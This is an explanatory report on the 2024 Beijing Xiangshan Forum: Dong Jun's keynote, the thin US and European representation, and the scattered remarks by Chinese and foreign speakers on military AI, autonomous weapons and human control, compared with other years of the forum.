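# The 2024 Beijing Xiangshan Forum and the debate on AI in warfare

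## What was the 2024 Beijing Xiangshan Forum, and what did Dong Jun say there?

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is China's main international conference on defence and security. It began in 2006 as a small meeting of scholars and now draws defence ministers, serving officers, diplomats and researchers from around the world. The eleventh forum took place at the Beijing International Convention Center from 12 to 14 September 2024. Two days before it opened, a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI had ended with a document that China declined to endorse, so the forum was an early chance to hear Chinese officials and officers on the subject. The most senior was Dong Jun, the defence minister, who gave the keynote speech on 13 September. He spoke briefly about new technology and, as far as press accounts show, did not name AI.

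### Organisers and history

The China Association for Military Science and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies run the forum. Their heads chaired the 2024 meeting, according to Szenes and P. Szabó (2024), in *XI. Xiangshan Fórum*. The two Hungarian academics spoke at the meeting, and the Chinese hosts paid for their trip. Despite the organisers' academic names, the forum has close ties to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Singapore's defence minister, Ng (2024), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, thanked Dong for inviting him and congratulated the strategic studies institute and the president of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute, on organising the forum.

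China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026), a notice from the PLA's English-language news site, traces the forum's growth over two decades from a "Track 2" meeting to a "Track 1.5" one. Nobody takes part in Track 2 talks as a serving official, while Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with scholars and retired officials. By the site's count, the number of participating countries rose over the same period from just over ten to more than a hundred.

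Because the forum mixes serving officials with retired officers, it is hard to tell which remarks reflect government policy. A defence minister speaks for his government, but a retired general on a panel may be repeating policy, trying out an idea or giving his own opinion, and news reports often don't make clear which.

The forum originally took place every two years. Szenes and P. Szabó date the switch to yearly meetings to 2014, with a break for Covid from 2020 to 2022, although their numbering allows for only one forum between 2016 and 2019. Both have taken part since 2014, and they say the forum's subject has steadily widened. The 2014 forum discussed regional security institutions, and the 2015 one discussed the security architecture of the Asia-Pacific. In 2016 the theme was global security governance, and they write that China made clear it wanted a say in shaping the new world order.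 The 2023 forum discussed the responsibilities of major powers, which Dong also addressed a year later.

AFP's *China defense minister calls for ‘negotiation’ to end Ukraine, Gaza wars* (2024) reports that the Beijing forum is commonly called China's "answer" to the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual defence meeting in Singapore. Both events bring together current and former defence ministers, chiefs of staff, senior officials and security experts, according to the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2024), an Israeli think tank. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, runs the Singapore meeting, whereas the hosts in Beijing have their own government's security doctrine to promote, and they promoted it heavily in 2024. INSS judged many of the ideas presented at the 2024 forum too general, and naive about the state of the world.

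### The 2024 programme

The forum's theme was "Promoting Peace for a Shared Future". *Defense Minister Phan Van Giang attends 11th Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, an article in the Vietnamese military daily People's Army Newspaper, listed four plenary sessions. The first was about how security cooperation might keep the Asia-Pacific stable and prosperous, and the second was about multipolarity and the changing international order. The third covered the place of the Global South, broadly the developing countries, in peaceful development, and the fourth covered international mechanisms for governing global security.

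Political leaders and military chiefs spoke in the plenaries. Szenes and P. Szabó, both Hungarian, treat the eight parallel sessions, each split into two panels, as the academic half of the event. Five sessions covered the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and the Asia-Pacific security order, Northeast Asia, Europe, the Middle East, and cooperation between China and the United States. The other three covered arms control, humanitarian crises and the use of groundbreaking technologies. Szenes and P. Szabó recall a strong Russian presence among the speakers and real arguments, especially over the war in Ukraine.

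The forum introduced evening seminars that year. They ran from 7.30 to 9 p.m. and covered maritime security, space security, terrorism, the narratives of modern war, peacebuilding in Africa and the application of AI. No plenary was devoted to AI, though the technology session may also have covered it.

Attendance figures for the forum range from 510 to more than 1,800, mostly because sources differ on who counts as a participant. Szenes and P. Szabó give 510 people from 90 countries and six international organisations. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported more than 500 representatives in *'Xiangshan Forum can help address security challenges'* (2024), and AFP counted more than 500 delegates. The official figure, in Xinhua's *Chinese defense minister urges pooling strength for peace in times of changes* (2024), is more than 1,800 guests.

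A China Military Online report from the time helps to reconcile these figures. As reprinted in MP-IDSA's *Sylloge on China* (2024), an Indian think tank's news digest, it lists more than 500 members of official delegations, as well as over 200 Chinese and foreign experts and scholars. The lower figures therefore seem to count the official delegations. Adding the experts brings the total to a little over 700, which still leaves about 1,100 people. Some of them were observers, whom *Beijing forum accumulates momentum for global security* (Ma, 2024) includes in the 1,800. Others were journalists, according to *Prof. Wu Xinbo Attends the 11th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Fudan University Institute of International Studies, 2024). Neither source gives a number for these groups. This explanation doesn't fully match the Hungarians' description of their 510 as including teachers and researchers. They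 may have applied the delegation figure to the whole audience, or some delegations may have brought academics along.

"More than 100 countries" would overstate the number of countries at the 2024 forum. Xinhua reported "over 100 countries and international organizations", which probably combines the two. The count of ninety countries and six organisations gives a total of 96, close to Xinhua's figure.

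The official delegations included more than 30 defence ministers and military chiefs. The United States sent a deputy assistant secretary of defence. Ma reported in the state magazine *Beijing Review* that over 60 percent of the representatives came from developing countries. Much of Dong's speech addressed them.

### Military AI, autonomous weapons and human control

Military AI is AI that armed forces use. Xie (2026) gives command decisions and uncrewed combat as examples in *聚焦第十三届北京香山论坛｜推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障*, a commentary by an Academy of Military Sciences author in the PLA's newspaper. An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that searches a stretch of road for tanks and strikes one without asking its operator. Human control is the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of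 force and answer for it. One form of control requires an officer to approve each strike that a computer proposes and gives the officer the time and information to refuse. States disagree about the exact definition of an autonomous weapon and how much control is enough.

### Dong Jun's keynote

Xi Jinping sent the forum a letter, which Dong delivered at the opening ceremony. According to the summary in *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the 11th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi wrote that China had been working to remove the root causes of international conflicts and improve global security governance. He hoped the forum would build consensus in a spirit of equality and openness. The summary contains nothing about technology.

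Press reports paraphrase Dong's speech and quote only scattered parts of it. Among official outlets, *China Daily* published a fairly full account, *All countries must unite for security, says defense minister* (Jiang, 2024). Most of the direct quotations come from RTHK and AFP.

Dong began with the idea that security is indivisible, meaning one country cannot make itself safe at the expense of others. Jiang reported that Dong asked states to look for the "greatest common denominator" among all parties instead of the interests of small groups. In Chinese official speech, "small groups" usually means American alliances and partnerships in Asia.

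He then said that major powers must take the lead in protecting global security, "abandon a zero-sum mindset and refrain from bullying the small and ...". A zero-sum mindset is the assumption that one country's gain must be another's loss. He also said that countries of any size or level of development should have an equal right to take part in international affairs. RTHK quoted him as saying that in a multipolar world "no one can afford to be an outsider or onlooker".

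Szenes and P. Szabó took this as veiled criticism of the United States, and they are surely right. They also report that Dong said military relations between the two countries had improved. That remark does not appear in the Chinese accounts of the speech, but it is consistent with the two militaries' contacts that year. Dong had met the American defence secretary in Singapore in May, and senior commanders from the two sides had spoken by video a few days before the forum.

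Dong said of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza that "promoting peace and negotiation is the only way out". He added that war has no winners and that the more acute a conflict becomes, the more the parties need to keep talking. According to Jiang, Dong also called for a fair and objective stance and for solutions that address root causes as well as symptoms. As reported, he offered no terms for either war. Chen Xiaodong, a vice foreign minister, was more specific about Gaza at the same forum. Ma recounts that he called for an early ceasefire, more humanitarian aid, full UN membership for Palestine and an international conference to set a timetable for a two-state solution. On Ukraine, Chen promised only further talks with all sides.

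The most practical part of Dong's speech was an offer of closer military ties, which his own ministry could follow up on. He said China would strengthen these ties with its neighbours and with developing countries in particular. According to AFP, he offered closer defence consultations and was willing to discuss signing bilateral and multilateral agreements on defence cooperation. The offer suited an audience drawn largely from the developing world.

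All of this fell under the Global Security Initiative, which Xi proposed in April 2022 and which Dong said the Chinese armed forces would "resolutely implement". Its central formula is "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, which Szenes and P. Szabó list as the first of six commitments. The others are respect for every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, adherence to the UN Charter, serious attention to every country's security concerns, the peaceful settlement of disputes, and security in both traditional and new domains. Chen Xiaodong (2024) devoted his whole speech, *Jointly Acting on the Global Security Initiative*, to the initiative and presented it as a new path to security.

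Few governments would reject these principles in public, and they are easy to sign up to because they specify little about what a state must do or stop doing. Szenes and P. Szabó, citing a Chinese institute's report from July 2024, write that China had already reached cooperation agreements with more than 100 countries to pursue the initiative's goals. They think the initiative is plainly intended to extend Beijing's security and military influence.

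Dong's speech was mild by the forum's standards. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexander Fomin, accused the United States of preparing for war in Asia by building new security blocs. A Chinese lieutenant general, He Lei, told journalists that China would "crush" any foreign incursion into its territory. Laurie Chen of Reuters found Dong's 2025 keynote more hawkish than his 2024 one.

### What he said about technology

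Two short passages bear on AI. In the first, Jiang reports Dong as saying that the Chinese military is willing to work with others to "enhance security governance in emerging fields". The phrase appears in a list, between practical military cooperation and guarantees for high-quality development. "Emerging fields" is a stock term in Chinese official language that normally covers AI, outer space and the deep sea, so Dong very probably meant to include AI. In this account, he did not say what the governance should consist of.

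AFP reported the second passage. Dong spoke against "the proliferation of national security concepts", so that "new technologies can better benefit the whole mankind". AFP took this as a likely reference to American efforts to block China's access to advanced technology. That reading is convincing, because Chinese officials had long complained that Washington stretches the idea of national security to justify trade restrictions. On that reading, Dong's one substantive remark on technology was about access to it rather than limits on its military use.

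The accounts by Xinhua, *China Daily*, *Beijing Review*, RTHK, AFP and the two Hungarians don't report Dong mentioning AI, autonomous weapons or human control. They are summaries, though, and could all have left out a passing mention of AI.

Dong returned to new technology in his keynote at the thirteenth forum, on 16 September 2026. According to Sputnik's *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), a Chinese-language account from the Russian state news agency, he warned of the militarised abuse of emerging fields and of risks spreading from one field to another. He proposed that countries discuss holding security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, in which they would assess risks, share experience and draw up rules. He said the aim was for emerging technologies to benefit all humanity. He had used almost the same words in 2024, but had attached them to a complaint about national security restrictions.

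Two foreign reports, Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* and CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), put AI in the headline. Chinese state media mostly gave it less attention. Xinhua's *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕* (Mei, 2026) reduced the speech's passage on AI to a promise to strengthen security governance in emerging fields, nearly the phrase *China Daily* had printed in 2024. The *Global Times* article *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026) listed six priorities from the speech without mentioning AI.

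The absence of AI from the official summaries of Dong's 2024 speech proves little, because the official summaries of his 2026 speech also omitted AI, which he did discuss. The foreign coverage is better evidence. AFP reported Dong's 2024 line on new technologies and explained it as a point about American restrictions. If he had proposed international talks on AI three days after the Seoul summit, AFP would very likely have reported that too. Even the 2026 proposal was modest. In Sputnik's account, Dong named no venue or date for the dialogues and did not say what the rules should require of a weapon or the people who use it.

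## Who came from the United States and other Western countries, and what part did they play?

Michael Chase, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, was the most senior American at the forum. By one participant's account, he gave no speech, and the Americans who did speak were mostly retired officials and academics. High-ranking European defence politicians stayed away.

### Michael Chase's rank

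Chase was deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, Taiwan and Mongolia. The deputy secretary, the under secretaries and the assistant secretaries all rank between that post and the secretary of defense. Officials at Chase's level run policy towards a handful of countries, so he knew the subject well, but he was far junior to Dong Jun and the other ministers who attended.

| Forum | Senior American official | Post |
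|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chad Sbragia | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for China |
| 2023 | Xanthi Carras | China country director |
| 2024 | Michael Chase | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, Taiwan and Mongolia |
| 2025 | The defence attaché | Embassy post in Beijing |
| 2026 | Xanthi Carras | Principal director for China |

He Lei, a retired lieutenant general and former vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences, told reporters on 12 September that Chase was more senior than the American who attended in 2023. *PLA wants to join hands with US for better bilateral ties* (Zhao, 2024) reports that the general took this as a sign that Washington was willing to communicate. *China kicks off top security forum amid global tensions* (Li, 2024), published by the German broadcaster DW, reports that Beijing also spoke of Washington's "unprecedented focus" on the event.

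The comparison with 2023 is correct, but 2023 is a low baseline because the forum had just resumed after the pandemic and China had not yet lifted its suspension of most military contacts. In 2019 Sbragia had held practically the same post as Chase, so the Reuters report *US expected to send senior Pentagon official to China military forum* (Ali and Chen, 2024) described Chase's rank as in line with the Pentagon's historical norms. An American official told Reuters anonymously that his attendance was not unprecedented but showed that Washington gave priority to military contacts at a tense time. Raymond Kuo of RAND, an American think tank, told Li that China was getting "roughly the same background and experience level" as before. The evidence supports the Pentagon's view better than Beijing's, because US representation in 2024 returned to its 2019 level but did not exceed it.

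Chinese officials had attached less weight to rank a year earlier. Days before the 2023 forum, the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, said that the ranks of those taking part in exchanges "are not the most important" and that the content mattered more (Fortune, 2023).

Judged by what its representatives said, the United States played a smaller part in the 2024 forum than in 2019. Sbragia spoke publicly in 2019, and Liu's South China Morning Post report, *China's rise does not make it America's competitor*, quoted him as saying that the American approach to the Indo-Pacific "includes China". He also implicitly criticized Beijing, saying that countries cannot tell the UN they support its principles and then not adhere to them. Szenes and P. Szabó write that Chase represented the United States in 2024 but did not speak. They mention this only in passing and could not have attended every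 session, but the press reports of his visit quote nothing he said on stage.

The United States and its allies lowered their representation in 2025, sending defence attaché delegations, according to Asia Society (2025). A defence attaché represents a country's armed forces at its embassy, so Washington did not need to send anyone to Beijing. Particle.news' *China's Xiangshan Security Forum Opens in Beijing as U.S. Sends Lower-Ranking Delegate*, a news aggregator's summary, adds that the United States and China held no defence dialogue alongside the forum that year.

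Carras returned in 2026 as principal director for China, a post that normally ranks just below Chase's. Sing Tao Daily's *香山論壇開幕多國派員出席* (2026), citing Voice of America, reported that the Pentagon had confirmed this but had not said whether Carras would meet Dong. Some observers again saw an upgrade in US representation, but this time a Chinese state tabloid was more careful. Global Times' editorial *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026) conceded that the level "does not break with established practice". The 2024 level had not either.

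### The defence talks after the forum

The Pentagon said in *DOD Delegation to Hold Talks With Chinese Counterparts in Beijing* (2024) that Chase's delegation would meet allies and partners on the sidelines of the forum and then hold talks with Chinese officers. A senior defence official said the meetings with allies would stress a shared vision for the region, including respect for international law and freedom of navigation. The official added that one would not hear this vision from China "and some of its friends who will be in attendance". That remark is odd if Chase then left the public speaking at the forum to them.

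The talks were the 18th Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a recurring meeting between defence officials of the two countries. They took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 September, starting on the forum's last day. Chase's counterpart was Major General Ye Jiang, deputy director of the international cooperation office of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Xi Jinping had agreed to restart military dialogue when he met President Biden in November 2023, and the two sides resumed the series in Washington in January 2024 after a gap of more than two years.

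According to the official American summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), Chase stressed the need for open lines of communication to keep competition from turning into conflict. He asked that the two sides complete their remaining planned meetings before the end of the year. He also raised Chinese actions against Philippine vessels in the South China Sea, China's support for Russia's defence industry, North Korean provocations and peace in the Taiwan Strait. Clark (2024) adds in *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, that the Americans urged China to encourage de-escalation in the Middle East.

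Neither document mentions AI. Both are American accounts that include almost nothing about what Ye raised, so AI may have been discussed but left out. The omission suggests that AI was not among the points Washington most wanted to publicise, even though China had declined to endorse the Seoul document only days earlier. The two governments had also held separate talks on AI in Geneva that May, so it may have seemed a matter for other officials.

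### The Americans who spoke

The most prominent American speaker was Rick Waters, a former deputy assistant secretary of state for China who ran the China practice of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. He appeared opposite Wu Xinbo, dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, in a "high-end interview" on China–US relations. Liu Xin, an anchor from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, moderated. Wu's institute reported a full audience.

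INSS gives the best account of the exchange. Wu concentrated on how the two countries should define their relationship. Waters wanted to examine what each side did, and he criticised China's conduct at sea and its military build-up, including its nuclear forces. He also raised Taiwan and the export of the synthetic opioid fentanyl. Neither man conceded much, but both wanted dialogue to continue because it lowers the risk of either side misreading the other's intentions.

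In *Beijing Review*, Ma quoted only Waters's remark that the United States needed "China's help in stabilizing a world that is on fire" and included none of his criticism. Waters may well have made the remark, which is compatible with everything INSS reports. But Chinese state media are often the only source for what a Western guest said at the forum, and this case shows that they can quote selectively.

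Wu also spoke at a separate session on 13 September, "The Right Way for China and the US to Get Along", alongside experts from the United States, South Korea, Israel and Britain. General He Lei spoke there too, and his speech appeared in Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024). He Lei said that China wanted to be a partner and friend of the United States, and that the two should not see each other as main strategic rivals. If Washington insisted on competing, he said, the contest should be like a race in which each runner keeps to his own track, not a boxing match in which one tries to knock the other down.

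The general then turned to risk management, though he and the Pentagon meant different things by it. Chase meant keeping lines of communication open despite disagreements, while He Lei thought the most important part was managing risks to China's "core interests", among which he named Taiwan and affairs in the South and East China Seas. He said the core of those interests must not be violated and called this the political foundation of the relationship. In effect, he was asking the United States to accept China's position on the main disputes first. The general was retired, so his remarks did not bind the government, but Zhao notes that he often speaks for China at international conferences.

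Sbragia was also back, now as a former official. He told *Beijing Review* that high-level military dialogue was a good sign and could help avert the worst outcomes. He spoke again in 2025, when Washington sent only its attaché. Sim reports in *Pete Hegseth signalled 'significant shift' in US China policy, says ex-Pentagon official* that Sbragia saw a change of policy in the American defence secretary's language about not seeking conflict. Feng and Shen (2026) report in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* that David Finkelstein of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, appeared with a former Chinese ambassador to Washington in a "high-end interview" on China–US relations at the 2026 forum.

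Former officials can speak more freely than Chase could, and Waters evidently did. Their attendance can also make the American presence look larger or more official than it is. The Organization for World Peace, for example, called Sbragia a "US representative" in a favourable account of the 2024 forum, although he had left government.

INSS found that the few former American officials and academics at the forum took part mainly in the sessions on China–US relations, China–Africa relations and AI. It does not mention Chase or his delegation, which is understandable if he said nothing in public.

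### Europe, NATO and the EU

INSS is almost certainly mistaken in listing Germany's defence minister among the participants. On 13 September, the day of Dong's keynote, the minister, Boris Pistorius, held a press conference with his Lithuanian counterpart, according to DW's *German navy vessels sail through Taiwan Strait* (2024). He spoke to reporters in Berlin, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Germany sails two warships through Taiwan Strait for the first time*. He was defending the passage of two German naval ships through the strait that day, which China had protested.

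The German analyst Bernt Berger also contradicts the INSS list. In *Xiangshan Forum*, Berger (2024) writes that high-ranking European defence politicians stayed away because they did not want to lend weight to the Global Security Initiative and thereby to a strategic rival's influence. Berger evidently meant the EU and its partners, since INSS also lists the defence minister of Belarus, a close ally of Russia, and Russia sent a deputy minister.

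Hungary, a member of both NATO and the EU, had at least two speakers. Szenes spoke on strengthening Europe's defence in the session on European security, and P. Szabó spoke in the session on Northeast Asia. Both are academics, and neither claims to have represented the Hungarian government.

It is harder to establish who came from NATO and the EU themselves. Li, citing Chinese state media, wrote that leaders and officials of international and regional organisations, including these two, were taking part, but gave no names or ranks. Zhang Weiwei, a Fudan professor, told *Beijing Review* that it was rare to see representatives of Russia, Ukraine and NATO sitting together, as they did in one parallel session. He also praised the forum for bringing together influential Russian scholars and former high-ranking Ukrainian officials. One of the Ukrainians was Oleksandr Chalyi, a former first deputy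 foreign minister. Zhang's "representatives" were therefore not necessarily serving officials, and NATO's could have been anyone from a serving diplomat to a retired officer.

### Unanswered claims and useful contacts

INSS argues that the thin Western attendance let Chinese claims dominate. Few Americans were in the sessions on the Middle East, Europe and the Asia-Pacific, so moderators and speakers could attack Washington's "warmongering policy" and present China as the power that seeks peace. According to INSS, nobody made China defend its assertive policy in the South China Sea or raised the risky loans, environmental damage and employment problems that have strained its relations with some developing countries.

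This criticism is convincing for the plenaries, where ministers gave speeches and the senior American was silent, but less so for the smaller sessions. INSS itself reports that Waters criticised China's actions at sea, and the two Hungarians recalled real arguments over Ukraine. Attendance alone would not have solved the problem. By INSS's own account, Americans took part in the discussion of China and Africa, yet nobody mentioned the complaints about loans and jobs. European governments had a reason to stay away, but as a result their ministers could not answer what others said about them.

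The more favourable view is that the forum brought together people who seldom meet. Chase had an informal conversation with He Lei, who gave him an Academy of Military Sciences badge showing the Great Wall and an olive branch. Chalyi said at the forum that Ukrainians were waiting for direct contact between presidents Zelensky and Xi. Closed-door meetings may have achieved more. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) quotes Jean Christophe Baron von Pfetten, who chairs a British institute, on a seminar at the 2025 forum where Russians and Ukrainians sat at the same table. He called this remarkable but claimed only that such meetings might keep the conflict from escalating. Xinhua had an interest in printing the compliment, but several of the forum's Western critics also accept that the conversations took place.

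The defence talks are weaker evidence for the forum's value than their timing suggests. Chase had already co-chaired a round in Washington in January without a forum to bring the two sides together, and the forum gave him a convenient date to travel for the September round. The Pentagon insisted afterwards that dialogue did not signal a change in its approach to China. USAGM's *US-China military leaders finish discussions on South China Sea, other issues* (2024), an Associated Press report, noted that nobody expected the talks to settle long-standing differences and that it was unclear whether they would continue after the American presidential election. Kuo told Li that such military contacts were more about "clarifying positions and red lines" than resolving the underlying tension.

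## What did speakers say about AI and new military technology?

Very little of what speakers said about military AI at the 2024 forum is on the public record. The programme included an evening seminar on AI and parallel sessions on new technology and arms control, but public accounts in Chinese and English don't give their exact titles or name their chairs and speakers. Reporters covered the subject better in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and most arguments that can be attributed to a named speaker come from those years.

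### The 2024 sessions

When China's Ministry of National Defense announced the programme in August 2024, it gave official titles for the plenaries but not for the eight parallel sessions. The subjects of the parallel sessions are known from Szenes and P. Szabó, who wrote in Hungarian, so "the use of groundbreaking technologies" and "international arms control" are translated descriptions and may differ from the official titles. Each session had two panels, so up to four panels in these two sessions could have dealt with military AI.

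The two Hungarians say only that the evening seminar was about the application of AI, which could cover anything from targeting to disaster relief. INSS does not name the Americans who took part in discussions of AI or report what they said.

AI may also have come up in two other events that the ministry announced without giving their subjects, a "leading experts dialogue" and a seminar for young officers and scholars. A dialogue among well-known experts at the 2025 forum was about AI.

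### Chen Xiaodong and He Lei

In the published text of his speech, Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong mentioned AI twice and said nothing about its military use. He first listed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese proposal from 2023, among China's contributions to rule-making in new fields, alongside a data security initiative and work on the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. He later named AI as an area for practical cooperation with developing countries, in a list that also included counter-terrorism, climate change and food security.

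Chen did not name any risk from military AI or propose a remedy for one, though he raised subjects that gave him the chance. According to China's 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, the initiative he cited asks states, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI cautiously and responsibly, but he did not mention this. His passage on conventional arms control covered landmine clearance and a UN protocol on firearms. He also supported the UN secretary-general's New Agenda for Peace, which calls for a treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons that work without human control, but he did not single out that part of it.

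He Lei, a retired lieutenant general who spoke to more reporters than almost anyone else at the forum, was not asked about AI in his main interviews. Li and Guo (2024), in *China welcomes diverse opinions at BXF, seeks harmony while upholding core interests*, asked him about the forum's theme, the South China Sea, Taiwan and military contacts with Washington. Zhao, in *Lt. Gen. He Lei*, an interview for the state broadcaster CGTN, raised nuclear weapons and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The general replied that China's nuclear forces speak only of "nuclear counterattack", never of "nuclear attack". The interviewer then moved on to Gaza without asking whether AI should have any part in such a decision. The questions mainly reflect the interests of Chinese state media that week, so the interviews offer little evidence of the general's views on AI.

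### Foreign speakers in 2024

Foreign guests' remarks on the subject are just as scarce. Ma's long round-up of the forum does not mention AI, but it reports that Vietnam's defence minister, Phan Van Giang, called for more cooperation on cybersecurity, a related subject. *War or Peace?* (2026), an unsigned web page, attributes to an unnamed Singaporean scholar the view that cooperation between China and the United States, even on AI, could benefit the world. The page went up almost two years after the forum and gets Chen Xiaodong's title wrong, so it is weak evidence even for such a general remark.

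Two stronger statements may date from 2024, but this is unconfirmed. In September 2026, Xie, the Academy of Military Sciences author, recalled in the PLA's newspaper what foreign guests had said at "previous forums". Gilles Carbonnier, then vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had called for binding international arrangements to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. Lampros Stergioulas, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI, had compared the danger of militarised AI to that of nuclear weapons. Xie gave no year for either remark. Carbonnier was due to give a keynote in 2023, so that year is a reasonable guess for his. Stergioulas told Feng and Shen that 2026 was his third forum, and he also spoke in 2025, so his remark could come from 2025 or earlier.

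### Chinese speakers in other years

Chinese speakers' views on AI are easier to trace at forums in other years. *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable* (Huang), in the South China Morning Post, covers the 2019 meeting. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025) and *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades* (Jiang, 2025), both in *China Daily*, cover the 2025 forum. The fullest account of the 2026 forum is *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道* (Pei, 2026), a report in the PLA's newspaper from the sessions on arms control, emerging technology and space.

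| Speaker | Year | Risk named | Cause given | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Yunzhu, retired PLA major general | 2019 | War becomes easier | Machines take soldiers' places, so fewer people die | None reported |
| You Guangrong, Academy of Military Sciences | 2025 | Military and civilian uses become hard to tell apart | The spread of uncrewed and AI-powered equipment | Joint governance of AI; openness instead of isolation |
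| Chen Zhimin, Fudan University | 2025 | Developing countries fall behind and lose influence over the rules | A few rich countries and companies control the core technology | UN leadership; open-source AI |
| Song Haitao, Shanghai AI researcher | 2025 | Ever more autonomous AI enters military use | Rapid technical progress | Governance of military AI under the UN |
| Shang Shimin, Academy of Military Sciences | 2026 | People lose control of technology | They give it up without noticing | None reported |
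| Guo Xiaobing, China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | 2026 | Arms control cannot keep up | Fast change, civilian uses and many different developers | None reported |
| Zhao Weibin, forum secretariat | 2026 | New fields lack binding rules | Space law dates from the 1960s and 1970s; cyberspace has no widely accepted binding rules | Rules that all states negotiate together |

In 2025 the Chinese speakers talked mostly about access and cooperation. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025), the Fudan University body that Chen Zhimin directs, summarised his address that year without mentioning military AI. The risks he listed were opaque models, deepfakes and AI-assisted crime. Even at a seminar on the evolution of warfare, Li gave space to Pakistani and Armenian guests who said that China's growing military strength was peaceful. A year later, Chinese researchers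 were discussing the loss of human control and the difficulty of verification in the PLA's newspaper.

The official programme also changed. *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum to Be Held at Beijing International Convention Center* (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2026) lists a parallel session called "Risks and Regulation of Military Applications of Emerging Technologies". Xie wrote that AI was more prominent on the agenda than before, and it did come up in the main speeches, including Dong Jun's keynote. But the 2023 forum had already discussed AI governance, so the scant reporting on 2024 probably reflects what reporters chose to cover as much as what people said.

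### Does AI make war easier to start?

Yao made this argument in 2019, when she directed a centre on defence relations with the United States at the Academy of Military Sciences. She accepted that robots could save lives by replacing people in combat, but worried that this might make war more acceptable. A government that expects few of its own soldiers to die has less to explain to their families and the public, so it may use force when it otherwise would not.

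The argument applies best to a strong state attacking a weak one that cannot hit back. Between well-armed states, the attacker still has to fear retaliation against its cities, economy and remaining forces, and robots at the front do little to protect them. A defender can also use cheap machines to inflict heavier losses on an invader, which might prevent a war.

Losing a machine instead of a crew can even make it easier to avoid escalation. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Sending a drone may still have been an easier decision than sending a pilot, as Yao would expect.

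Yao's argument applies to uncrewed weapons in general. AI strengthens it by allowing a few people to send out many machines, even where radio links fail. But drones have not yet removed soldiers from large wars. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of them and still lost very many people. The incentive Yao identified is real, but it is one of several, and not all of them encourage war.

### Faster decisions and less time to correct errors

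Lora Saalman, an American researcher, warned in 2019 that a race to develop AI, especially for weapons, could destabilise the global order. By 2025, she was working at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She said that year that AI and cyberattacks were speeding up conflicts and leaving less time for communication, according to China Daily's *Lora Saalman* (2025).

By 2026 officials were saying similar things. The Reuters report *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) quotes Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, as saying that new technology was "compressing the strategic timeline". Ali added that false information could destroy public trust before a government had time to respond. Pakistan and its neighbour India both have nuclear weapons, so he had good reason to worry about short warning times.

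Speed makes errors more dangerous. Suppose a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Officers with half an hour can check other sensors or telephone the other side. But if software recommends a response within seconds, and the officers believe their opponent's software is doing the same, they may feel they have no time to check. Chinese writers in 2026 described how the first mistake could arise. Xie warned that biased data could magnify a strategic misjudgement, and Pei reported concern about AI "hallucinations", false outputs that look plausible.

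AI could also give commanders more time to think, for example by sorting satellite images in minutes instead of hours. Whether they use the time that way depends largely on what they expect the enemy to do, and both sides are under pressure to act quickly because each fears the other will act first. This pressure makes the warning persuasive, particularly for missile defence and nuclear forces.

In *China Daily*'s report of her interview, Saalman praised gatherings like the Xiangshan Forum as places where countries can come to understand each other's positions. This is a weak remedy for the danger she warned about. It may reduce suspicion beforehand, but an annual conference would not help an officer with three minutes to decide. Hotlines would address the problem more directly, as would agreements to keep certain decisions away from software.

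### Keeping people in control

The ICRC had a detailed proposal before the 2024 forum. Its article *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, written for the 2023 meeting by a staff member about to join the AI discussion there, described three risks. AI could make autonomous weapons more dangerous, increase the harm that cyber and information operations do to civilians, and weaken human judgement in war. The author considered using AI to direct decisions on nuclear weapons one of the most worrying ideas.

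The organisation wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour is unpredictable, such as weapons controlled by machine learning. It wanted specific limits on all others. It and the UN secretary-general had just asked states to finish negotiating such rules by 2026.

Jürg Lauber, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in Beijing that the growing autonomy of weapons made it more urgent to preserve human judgement and control over the use of force. He also acknowledged some benefits of AI. Pei reported general agreement among the experts that weapons must stay under human control.

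It is easy to agree on human control when nobody says what it requires. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target a computer has chosen is formally in control, but can do little except trust the computer. Shang's remark about people giving up control without noticing describes this problem well. But as far as the reports show, neither he nor the other Chinese speakers said how much time or information an operator must have, and none of them endorsed the ICRC's two bans.

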